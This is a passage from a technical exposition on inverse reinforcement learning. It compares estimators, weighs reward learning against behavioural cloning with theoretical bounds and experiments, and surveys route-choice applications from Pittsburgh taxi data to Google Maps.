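| Estimator | Distance | Runs converged | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 0.0004 | 3 of 3 | 12 |
| Conditional choice probability | 0.008 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| GLADIUS, a neural-network method | 0.22 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Causal entropy | 0.36 | 0 of 3 | 251 |
| Causal entropy with a neural reward | 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 11 |
| AIRL | 0.62 | 0 of 3 | 114 |

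The gap between the first and fourth rows is weak evidence about maximum causal entropy as a principle. Both estimators use the same behaviour model and three features, and the feature-matching gradient is the gradient of the likelihood that nested fixed point maximises. If both had reached the maximum, they would have produced the same estimates. The causal-entropy estimator did not converge in any of its three runs, and its policy collapsed in one of them.

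With only three replications, one such failure strongly affects the average. The simulated agents also behaved exactly as the economists' model assumes, and their reward consisted of exactly the features the model was given. Three correct features are enough to predict behaviour in cells no agent visited, whereas a neural network's predictions there are unreliable. Real agents, or data from many starting cells, could produce a different ranking.

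The test compares action probabilities rather than weights, which is sensible here. The true reward includes a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. If an agent arrives after T steps, the bonus is multiplied by γ^(T − 1) and the step penalty by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Both amounts depend on T only through γ^T, so raising the bonus can have the same effect on behaviour as raising the step penalty. The environment therefore fails the rank test, and even an estimator with a perfect fit could not recover the two weights separately.

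### Matching the method to the task

| Property of the task | Methods to consider | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Small state space, known dynamics | Nested fixed point, causal entropy | Check that the estimator has converged. |
| Large state space | IQ-Learn, AIRL, Q-based variational inference, loop-free recovery for continuous actions | Networks have to guess in states without data. |
| Unknown dynamics, but the learner can practise | AIRL, IQ-Learn | AIRL's guarantee needs a state-only reward and certain outcomes. |
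| Unknown dynamics, recordings only | IQ-Learn, loop-free recovery, reward centroids | A built-in rule, not the data, chooses among shaped rewards. |
| Good features available | Nested fixed point, causal entropy | Run the rank test first. |
| No features | AIRL or IQ-Learn with networks, GRACE if a program can read the state | A good score at the task does not confirm the trade-offs. |
| Thin data | A few well-chosen features with an exact solver, or a Bayesian method | The features or the prior determine the reward where there is no data. |
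| Broad data | Conditional choice probability, neural rewards | More data does not remove the ambiguity from shaping. |
| Uncertainty needed | Monte Carlo sampling on small tasks, Q-based variational inference on large ones | The prior still matters, however much data there is. |

A single task can call for conflicting methods. Suppose a hospital has records of how doctors treat a rare disease and wants to know how they weigh side effects against survival. The many possible patient states favour a neural network, but the small number of patients favours a short list of features. Because the hospital wants to learn the trade-off, the features are the better choice, even if it has to merge patient states until an exact solver can handle them.

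She can then refit the same records with a different anchor, penalty or prior. If the fit stays equally good but the estimated trade-off changes, the estimate came from her assumption rather than from the doctors' decisions.

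## Deciding whether to estimate a reward or copy the behaviour

Estimating a reward takes more work than behavioural cloning, and the observer still has to plan with the reward to produce any behaviour. She can't avoid the extra work if she wants to know the agent's trade-offs, but if she only wants to reproduce or predict behaviour, she has to decide whether a reward would help.

### Which is simpler to describe

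Ng and Russell argued for rewards on the grounds of simplicity, calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) quotes this line when listing the benefits of inverse methods. One benefit is that a small set of candidate rewards leaves only a small set of policies to consider. On an 8 by 8 grid with five actions, specifying one action for every cell takes 149 bits. If the observer knows that the agent is walking to some cell by a shortest route, six bits specify the cell, and the observer can work out a shortest route from the map. With fewer possibilities, fewer demonstrations are generally enough to choose among them.

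Some policies, however, are simpler than any informative reward that explains them. Suppose a guard always walks clockwise around a building, through a ring of cells. Her whole policy is "go clockwise". No reward that depends only on the cell can explain why she always prefers going clockwise to turning back, because the cell ahead would always have to be worth more than the cell behind, and values can't keep rising all the way around a ring. A reward of 1 for each clockwise step explains her behaviour, but it only restates the policy. A soft-optimal agent's policy can always be restated as a reward in this way, because the log-policy reward fits whatever the agent does. A reward therefore never has to be much longer than the policy, but it isn't always shorter.

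An agent also needs a model of the environment, or a chance to practise in it, to turn a reward into behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes ALVINN, a system from the 1980s that copied human steering from camera images. Its network had a single hidden layer of five units, yet it drove a vehicle across North America. A reward for staying in the lane may be just as simple, but to plan with it ALVINN would have needed to predict how steering changes the camera image. The same survey describes a four-legged robot that planned its footsteps with a reward recovered from demonstrations. Each new terrain required different steps, so here learning the reward was more useful than copying the steps.

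Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Learn policies or goals?* argues that the two approaches complement each other. Christiano had proposed training AI systems to take the actions a human overseer would most approve of, rather than to pursue the outcomes people want. Critics replied that goals are easier to learn than policies, that feedback on individual decisions is expensive, and that such a system could never exceed its overseer's judgment.

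Christiano answers the first two objections by arguing that a system seeking approval can use inverse reinforcement learning as a tool. It can watch what people do, infer what they want and help them get it, because people tend to approve of that. It then needs only a little feedback to confirm that this works. It can also depart from the inferred goal when it predicts that people would object to the consequences. In response to the third objection, he suggests that overseers use another AI system to help them judge actions.

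This argument applies only to a learner that can choose its own methods. A classifier trained on a fixed set of recordings can't decide to infer goals, so an observer who uses one still has to choose between estimating a reward and copying the behaviour.

### An error bound that favours copying

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked directly whether estimating a reward is worth the trouble. They began with a guarantee for copying. Let ε be the probability that the copy and the expert choose different actions, measured on the states in the data, and let R_max be the largest reward in absolute value. Then

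expert's value − copy's value ≤ 2 · C · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

The constant C measures how much the states in the data differ from those the expert goes on to visit. It equals 1 if the data follow the expert's long-run distribution of states. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the copy can make a mistake at any time, and the other because a mistake can reduce all later rewards.

They compared this bound with the only similar one they knew of for an inverse method, the bound for SCIRL, which finds feature weights by solving a classification problem. SCIRL's bound has the same kind of term for classification errors, plus a term for errors in estimating the expert's long-run feature totals. Its constant can also exceed 1 even when the data follow the expert's distribution. Judging by the bounds alone, estimating a reward adds sources of error without removing any.

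This is weak evidence for copying. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound for copying is 20,000 · ε, but the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the copy errs on fewer than 1% of decisions. The two bounds also limit different quantities. The bound for copying limits the loss under the expert's true reward, whatever that reward is, while SCIRL's bound limits how far the expert falls short of optimal under the recovered reward. A recovered reward of zero everywhere would make that shortfall zero.

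### A hundred random decision problems

Piot and colleagues then tested copying and inverse methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and each action led to one of 2 to 5 possible next states. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still kept more than a third of its value. An exact planner computed the expert's policy from the true reward.

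Each learner saw one demonstration of 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers repeated each test with 100 different demonstrations per problem. One learner was a classifier that copied the expert's actions. The other two were inverse methods, SCIRL and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the latter also received 50 short recordings of random behaviour. The score was the share of the expert's value that the learner failed to achieve, averaged equally over all starting states.

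They repeated the experiment with three kinds of reward:

| Expert's reward | Result with the original dynamics |
|---|---|
| A separate random number for every state-action pair | The classifier did better as demonstrations grew longer. |
| Zero for all but at most one pair in 50 | The inverse methods did better, and the classifier had trouble with short demonstrations. |
| A random number for every state, whatever the action | The inverse methods did better, and the classifier did worse than with sparse rewards. |

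Piot and colleagues suggest that planning ahead matters more when the immediate reward says less about which action is best. The difference in value between two actions has two parts:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = [R(s, a) − R(s, b)] + γ · ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] )

The first part is the difference in immediate reward, and the second is the difference in later reward. If every state-action pair has its own random reward, the first part is often large. With standard normal rewards, the best of five actions earns about 1.2 on average, and the best of ten about 1.5, so an agent that always takes the action with the best immediate reward does well. If the classifier picks a wrong action, it loses some reward on that step but usually lands in a state with another good option. An inverse method has to estimate hundreds of unrelated rewards from one demonstration.

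If the reward depends only on the state, every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the choice depends entirely on where the action leads. A wrong action can take a copied policy into states where it has no expert example to follow. Inverse methods can plan a way back from there. With sparse rewards, most choices make no difference to the immediate reward, but an error near one of the few rewarded actions loses a lot of reward.

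The design favoured the inverse methods because they planned with the exact dynamics, which the classifier never used. The classifier also stored a separate entry for each state and action, so it learned nothing about states outside the demonstration, although the score counted all states equally. A copying method that generalises between similar states would probably lose by less, and an inverse method that has to estimate the dynamics would probably have a smaller advantage.

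In a further experiment, the researchers changed the dynamics of each problem, making 50 versions in which every action could lead to the same states as before but with different probabilities. They also tested a perfect copy of the expert's old policy, which is the best that any copying method could produce.

When every state-action pair had its own reward, the perfect copy remained close to optimal under the new dynamics, and the classifier was still the better choice. With sparse rewards, the perfect copy did much worse than an expert who had adapted to the new dynamics, and the inverse methods outperformed it once they had enough data. They needed less data to do so when rewards depended only on the state. More demonstrations can't help a copier here, because the policy it is copying was suited to the old dynamics.

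### When a verifier is easier to learn than a generator

Recent work on language models tests the simplicity argument in another setting. Developers often train a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They can adjust the model directly to make the preferred answers more probable, or they can first fit a reward model that scores whole answers and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model acts as a *verifier* and the language model as a *generator*.

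The second route looks wasteful because the reward model's scores can't add information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both routes produce the same policy if the two models can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

In practice, learning a reward model first worked better than training directly on the preferences. The researchers trained language models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm for both methods. With the reward-model method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training continued on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than with direct training. The gap stayed about the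 same when the researchers used less of the preference data.

They explain the gap with a version of Ng and Russell's argument. A good summary may be easier to recognise than to write. If so, the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and later training considers only policies that do well under such a rule. In a maze, for example, learning the reward requires examples showing that paths which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than others, while learning the policy directly requires knowing the best direction in every cell.

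Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model ranked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the later training made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from the extra training alone.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gain would vanish if judging were as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries. With so few steps there is little to plan, and a policy is hardly more complex than a reward. The gain shrank to about one percentage point. Second, they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written summary, and found no gain. A verifier for this score would need the human-written summary, and a generator that had it could repeat it.

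The two-word test resembles Piot and colleagues' problems with a separate reward for every action. In both cases, neither planning ahead nor the reward mattered much. The evidence comes from only one type of task and from comparisons between answers instead of demonstrations, but it supports judging simplicity separately for each task.

An observer who expects the reward to be simple should also choose an inverse method that represents the reward itself, rather than one that fits Q. A soft-optimal policy follows directly from Q, so a method that fits Q is learning something about as complex as the policy. Swamy and colleagues (2023) make the related criticism that, because Q depends on the dynamics, IQ-Learn and similar methods use data to learn about the dynamics and then have to remove their effect to obtain a reward.

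### How copying errors compound

A driver trained to copy an expert can match it on 99% of decisions and still do badly on a long trip. Suppose the driver leaves the road with probability 0.01 at each step and stays off because it has never seen how to get back. Over 10 steps, it spends about 0.5 steps off the road on average. Over 100 steps, it spends about 37, which is about 70 times as many on a trip ten times as long. If it could return to the road after one step, it would average about 1 step off the road over the same 100 steps.

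Researchers call this effect *compounding errors*. In the worst case, an error rate of ε over T steps reduces total reward by an amount proportional to εT². The squared factor in the bound for copying arises for the same reason, since a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100 steps.

Inverse methods that let the learner practise in the environment can do better, because the learner sees the consequences of its own mistakes during training. Swamy and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an environment of three rows. At each step the learner moves up, moves down or stays in its row, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step in the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row.

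Suppose the learner has an unremovable flaw: on the second step it slips down one row with probability 0.1, and after that it always goes straight. A learner trained by behavioural cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle row on the first step. If it then slips, it spends the rest of the episode in the bottom row, so its average loss over 100 steps is 9.9. A learner that has practised with its own later behaviour moves up on the first step, so a slip takes it only to the middle row and it loses nothing.

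Copying the expert's first action is the wrong choice here because the expert never slips. A classifier counts every disagreement with the expert as an equal error, although some are harmless and others ruin the episode.

This advantage depends on being able to practise. An observer with only recordings, and no simulator or reliable model of the environment, can't find out which mistakes are serious.

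### What practice costs

A standard inverse method can need a huge amount of practice, because in the worst case it has to search the whole environment each time it updates the reward. If there are two actions, 30 steps and only one rewarded path, there are about a billion paths to try. The 2023 paper proves that the number of interactions can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Demonstrations can reduce the search. Swamy and colleagues start the learner in states that the expert visited, so the number of interactions it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. But because the learner no longer has to reach those states by itself, its errors compound again in the worst case. Their practical method mixes these starts with ordinary ones, and it learned simulated control tasks faster than standard inverse methods.

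Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* that, without further assumptions, no efficient inverse method can learn a policy competitive with the expert's in the worst case. The follow-up paper by Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, explains that this difficulty arises when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot's joints may not allow it to move as a person does.

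The obstacle is the amount of interaction the learner needs, not a shortage of demonstrations. In the hardest environments, the number of queries has to grow in proportion to the number of candidate policies, even if the learner can ask the expert how valuable any action is. With two actions and a horizon of H steps, there can be 2^H candidates. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs relatively few demonstrations, but it compares every pair of policies the learner could use, which is impossible for neural networks.

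They also give a condition that removes the difficulty. At the states the expert visits, the learner's best available policy must improve on its current one almost as much as a free choice of actions would. This must hold for every candidate reward and every current policy. The learner doesn't have to match the expert's actions, but it needs alternatives that are nearly as good. Let g be the largest shortfall in this improvement, e the error of the planning step, n the number of rounds of training and M the number of candidate rewards. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's total loss is then at most

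H · g + H² · e + H · √(ln M / n)

More practice reduces the second and third terms. The first remains, but it grows in proportion to the horizon and not to its square.

Even so, the expert's states may be the wrong places to practise. A robot that can't jump as high as a person gains little from practising a dunk near the basket, because it will never reach that position, and would do better to learn a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from weaker demonstrators whose behaviour the learner can reproduce. In simulated tasks, these states helped when they covered those that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

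Copying is still unsafe in the hardest environments. A copier avoids the search, but it will inevitably make some errors and cannot discover which of them will compound.

### How much data a reward needs

The amount of data needed also depends on what the observer wants to know about the reward. Finding one reward that fits the behaviour is trivial, so theorists have studied how much data it takes to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits.

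Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound. In the worst case, the number of samples is at least a constant times

(H³ · S · A / ε²) · ( log(1/δ) + S )

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The estimate has accuracy ε if every member of the true set has a member of the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in any single reward, and vice versa. The probability of missing this accuracy is at most δ. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

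The observer already knows the expert's policy and can sample the result of any action in any state, so she needs samples only to learn the dynamics. Even then, halving ε requires four times as many samples. Moving from an 8 by 8 grid to a 16 by 16 grid, with δ = 1/32, raises the bound about 15-fold. Sampling every state and action equally often comes close to the bound, so choosing samples more cleverly would not help much in the worst case.

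The same paper shows that restricting the reward can make the estimate less stable. Suppose one action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one, while another action leads to each exactly half the time. The expert takes the first action. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer can infer that the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one. But if a small sampling error puts her estimate of the first action's chance of reaching the good state just below one half, she will infer the opposite. Rewards that depend only on the state are still easier to identify when the dynamics are known exactly. Metelli and colleagues add that this instability doesn't rule out learning such rewards by other means.

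Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that the inverse problem is "not much harder" in a certain sense. Their algorithms need data and computing time that grow only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. One works from recordings alone, if they cover the relevant states well enough. It lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce, so that a planner won't act on rewards that may not exist.

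This is consistent with the negative result of 2024. The hardest environments in that result have about 2^H states, where H is the horizon, so complexity that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in H. The algorithms are efficient for a small grid, but not for an environment where every sequence of actions leads to a different state.

Large environments cause a further problem for anyone who wants the whole feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of samples of the expert's behaviour needed to estimate this set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when both the rewards and the dynamics are linear in known features. An observer of a driver, for example, can't sample every possible traffic situation.

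Their alternative is to ask how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations. The measure is the expert's shortfall:

shortfall(r) = best possible total reward under r − expert's total reward under r

Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. If a candidate reward assigns 1 to the cake, 0.99 to the muffin and −1 to the soup, the muffin's shortfall from the best option is 0.01. If another candidate assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to the muffin, the shortfall is 2. The feasible set excludes the first candidate, which is nearly right about this person, along with the second, which is badly wrong.

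The observer can estimate the expert's total reward by averaging over recorded episodes, without knowing what the expert would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to suboptimal experts. When d known features describe the environment linearly, the number of exploratory episodes needed grows with d² and doesn't depend on the number of states. An observer with ten suitable features and a few theories about what a driver wants could test those theories in an environment with millions of states. The test can only count against a theory, because many different rewards have a shortfall of zero.

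## Inferring preferences and destinations from road routes

Drivers' routes through a road network suit inverse reinforcement learning unusually well. The observer has a digital map that lists features of every stretch of road, such as its length, speed limit and number of lanes. The dynamics are nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left almost always ends up on the road to the left. A complete recording of a trip also shows its destination. Traffic affects the model only through travel times, so the model can ignore how individual drivers react to one another.

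In the usual model, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn onto the next segment. The destination is an *absorbing state*, which the driver never leaves and where she receives no further reward. Without discounting, the reward of a route is the sum of the rewards of its segments and turns. As before, a maximum-entropy driver with λ = 1 takes each route with probability exp(reward)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from the start to the destination. Transport researchers reached the same formula through the economists' model and call it *recursive logit*. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) sets out the assumptions under which the two models coincide. Researchers usually fit the weights on features such as time and cost by maximum likelihood, as *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes.

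The destination changes from trip to trip, but the weights can stay the same, so thousands of trips give the observer thousands of slightly different environments with the same reward. Each new pair of start and destination can offer new trade-offs. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason for learning rewards instead of policies. A network with 900,000 possible turns needs at most 900,000 reward values. If it has 300,000 segments and any of them can be the destination, a full table of policies needs 300,000 times as many entries, or 270 billion.

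Shaping still makes some preferences impossible to infer. Every route between two places has the same net change in altitude, so no trip can show how much a driver likes to end up higher than she started. The total metres climbed differ between routes, so her choices can reveal how much weight she gives to climbing.

### A toll road and a free road

Suppose drivers choose between a free road and a toll road that costs 3 euros and saves 10 minutes. Let *a* be the cost of a minute and *b* the cost of paying a euro, both in units of reward, with λ = 1. If 62% of drivers take the toll road, then

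10a − 3b = log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5

One equation can't determine two weights. All of these pairs predict the same 62%:

| a, per minute | b, per euro | Euros the driver would pay to save a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

More than half the drivers pay 3 euros to save 10 minutes, so in this model a minute is worth more than 30 cents.

To pass the rank test, the observer needs a second pair of routes with a different ratio of time to toll. Suppose another toll road saves 5 minutes for 3 euros, and 38% of drivers take it. Then 5a − 3b ≈ −0.5. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 5a = 1, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. This means a driver would pay 40 cents to save a minute.

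With 100 drivers at each pair of roads, the standard errors are about 0.06 for *a* and 0.15 for *b*, so the estimates would still be rough. The calculation also assumes that drivers in both places have the same weights and that the roads differ only in time and toll.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In an early large application, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS recordings of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers matched the recordings to a network of more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 turns, which gave them about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

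They described each route by 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with a given number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right. To save time, their maximum entropy method considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes for each trip.

The researchers compared it with three alternatives. The simplest predicted the fastest route. *Maximum margin planning* looked for weights under which the observed route scores better than the others by a margin. The third assumed a Boltzmann-rational driver, and the researchers tested both its most likely route and the route that scored best under its weights. They gave each method the trip's start and destination.

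| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the costs clearly helped, but the choice between the maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational models mattered less. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned than in their best guesses. On average (in the geometric mean), the maximum entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes 2.9 times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did.

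Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and split later. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two roads at A with equal probability, so the three routes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A maximum-entropy driver takes each route a third of the time. The Boltzmann-rational probabilities also change on the return trip from B, although the routes are still equally good.

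Later that year, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same recordings but trained on 80% of the trips and added more features, including the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment. The average match rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched on at least 90% of their distance, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route. Since the training share changed too, the improvement over the first study doesn't measure the value of the extra features. In a cleaner comparison on 55,725 decisions at intersections, adding the time of day and traffic reports raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

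They also tried copying the drivers with a *Markov model*, which predicted the turn drivers had most often taken before in the same circumstances. Its accuracy reached 86.2% at best when it used the last few segments driven. When it used the destination instead, accuracy fell from 85.8% with the whole map as a single destination to 59.3% with the map divided into four million cells, because fewer earlier trips had ended in the same cell. The learned costs avoided this problem because every trip contributed to the same weights.

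### Predicting where a taxi is going

Once the observer has the costs, she can leave them fixed and treat the destination as unknown. This is goal inference with Bayes' rule, on the same recordings. If a taxi has driven from A to B, then

P(destination | A to B) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

Each Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes between the two places. The cost of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels.

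Suppose the stretch from A to B costs 4, and the best route to each destination is so much better than the others that the others barely affect the sums. The station costs 10 from A and 6 from B, so going through B adds nothing to the taxi's cost of getting there. The airport costs 10 from A and 9 from B, so going through B adds 3. With equal priors, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the station.

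The first study tested this with five destinations around the city. In one example the taxi headed west, which nearly ruled out three destinations in the east. The other two remained plausible, and their relative probabilities depended mostly on the prior.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* made the task harder by withholding the full set of possible destinations. Each method predicted the destinations of 1,881 new trips as points on the map. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations. For the Markov model and *Predestination*, an earlier method by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz, it shows the best of several versions at each stage. Predestination assumes only that drivers move efficiently towards their destinations across a grid, and does not learn which roads they prefer.

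| Method | 10% of trip seen | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Predestination | 7.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Learned costs, most probable place | 11.2 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Learned costs, average place | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The last two rows come from the same posterior. Early in a trip, the average of the possible destinations is a safe guess because it is never very far from any of them, but it may be a place where nobody is going. A small error in kilometres therefore doesn't mean the method has identified the goal.

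Detailed preferences mattered less for predicting destinations than for predicting routes. When the destination was known, routes predicted from learned preferences matched far more trips than the fastest route did. When it was unknown, Predestination, which assumes little more than that drivers don't go out of their way, did about as well as the learned preferences in the middle of the trip. Taxi destinations are also hard to predict because taxis visit so many places. Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict and their routes somewhat harder.

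### A reward for Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the Google Maps road network, with about 200 million states and 110 million training trips. The standard maximum entropy method works poorly at this scale.

The first is the number of planning steps. The algorithm starts with a value only at the destination, and each step passes information back one road segment, so it needs at least as many steps as there are segments on the longest of the shortest paths across the network.

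The second is that Z can become infinite. Suppose every segment leads on to two others and costs c. Each extra segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies each route's weight, exp(−cost), by exp(−c). If c is below log 2, about 0.69, the longer routes together outweigh the shorter ones, and the model predicts a driver who never arrives. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when costs approached zero, and proved that this happens when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the costs exceeds 1.

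Their method, *receding horizon inverse planning*, plans carefully for the next H steps and cheaply after that:

1. Find the cheapest route to the destination from every segment with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method.
2. Starting from those values, apply the soft Bellman equation H times.
3. From points along a recorded trip, follow the resulting random policy for H steps, then the cheapest route to the destination.
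4. Compare the simulated routes with the recorded one and adjust the costs.

Older algorithms are special cases. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational model, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy. A larger H takes more computation. In a test with rewards that were weighted sums of features, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Accuracy differed by only about 0.3 percentage points between H = 1, H = 10 and maximum entropy, so speed was the main gain. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest.

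Route accuracy improved by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, compared with a baseline that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Both figures are relative increases in the share of trips whose predicted route exactly matched the recorded one.

| Trips | Hand-tuned baseline | Receding horizon | Best other inverse method |
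|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | Not tested |
| Driving, nine metropolitan areas | 42.7% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | 44.8% | 55.6% | 55.5% |

The driving gain was measured worldwide, but the two-wheeler gain was measured only in the nine areas because there was no worldwide two-wheeler data. The new method's gain over the best other inverse method was 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122), so neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

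Most of the improvement over the baseline came from a more detailed reward. For driving in the nine areas, a weighted sum of features matched 45.5% of trips. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment raised this to 50.3%. Some of these adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training gave that segment a large positive adjustment. This helps drivers who need the road, but we can't infer from it what they would trade for a shorter trip.

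### Other recent models of route choice

In 2022, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* applied the adversarial method AIRL to taxi trips in Shanghai. Standard AIRL produced trips that looped or never arrived, because its reward ignored the destination. Giving the networks the destination as an input fixed this. About 80% of trips with fewer than 15 road segments followed the shortest path, and the models hardly differed on them, so an observer needs longer trips to learn much about preferences.

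Transport researchers have also developed the *perturbed utility* model, which spreads traffic over the whole network at once. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) fits this model to individual trips without listing candidate routes. It notes that recursive logit is still hard to use on large networks because it requires inverting large matrices. Tran and colleagues warn that different combinations of routes can produce the same traffic on each road, so the model's traffic flows don't determine what individual travellers prefer.

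Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, estimated separate costs for each trip, using 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul. A neural network assigns a cost to every road segment based on the driver's past driving style, the details of the trip and traffic conditions. The predicted route is the one with the lowest total cost, and training adjusts the network to make that route resemble the recorded one. The score is the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

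| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Costs for each trip | 0.666 |
| Neural network choosing among ten candidate routes | 0.533 |
| Perturbed utility | 0.489 |
| AIRL | 0.445 |
| Recursive logit | 0.422 |

The scoring favoured AIRL and recursive logit over the method with ten candidates. It used the best of 30 sampled routes for each of the first two, but averaged over all ten candidates for the other method.

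Since rescaling the costs doesn't change the cheapest route, Kim and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the costs close to observed travel times. Without the penalty, the score fell to 0.505. The estimated costs differed from observed times mainly near the route, which they took as evidence that drivers think only about that part of the network. The penalty alone could produce this pattern, because costs far from the route rarely affect which route is cheapest, so the penalty keeps them near the observed times.

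They also interpret the costs as the times that drivers perceive. One driver took a 13.6-minute route when an 11.5-minute route was available. According to the model, she thought the faster route would take 25.9 minutes. Much of the difference came from a congested motorway slip road. But a driver who knew the true times and hated merging would have made the same choice. The two explanations predict different reactions to accurate traffic information, which could correct a mistaken belief but wouldn't change a dislike of merging.

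### What a detour can mean

Features that vary together are a problem even in very large datasets. The model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* counts each mile of a route three times: by road type, by speed range and by number of lanes. Adding 1 per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting 1 per mile from the cost of every speed range leaves the total cost of every route unchanged. The taxi data can therefore show how drivers compare one road type with another, but not how much of a mile's cost comes from its road type and how much from its speed.

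A missing feature can have a similar effect. In the toll example, suppose both toll roads are also more comfortable, and drivers value this at 0.3. An observer who doesn't know about the comfort solves 10a − 3b = 0.8 and 5a − 3b = −0.2, gets a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and concludes that drivers value a minute at 50 cents instead of 40. Her model fits both frequencies perfectly, so she needs toll roads with different prices to have any chance of noticing the error.

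Navigation apps can distort the estimate further. Suppose an app recommends the faster toll road in both places, 30% of drivers follow it without thinking, and the rest choose as before. The shares on the toll roads rise to 74% and 56%. An observer who assumes that all the drivers made their own choices gets a = 0.15 and b = 0.17, so a minute appears to be worth about 91 cents, more than twice the true value.

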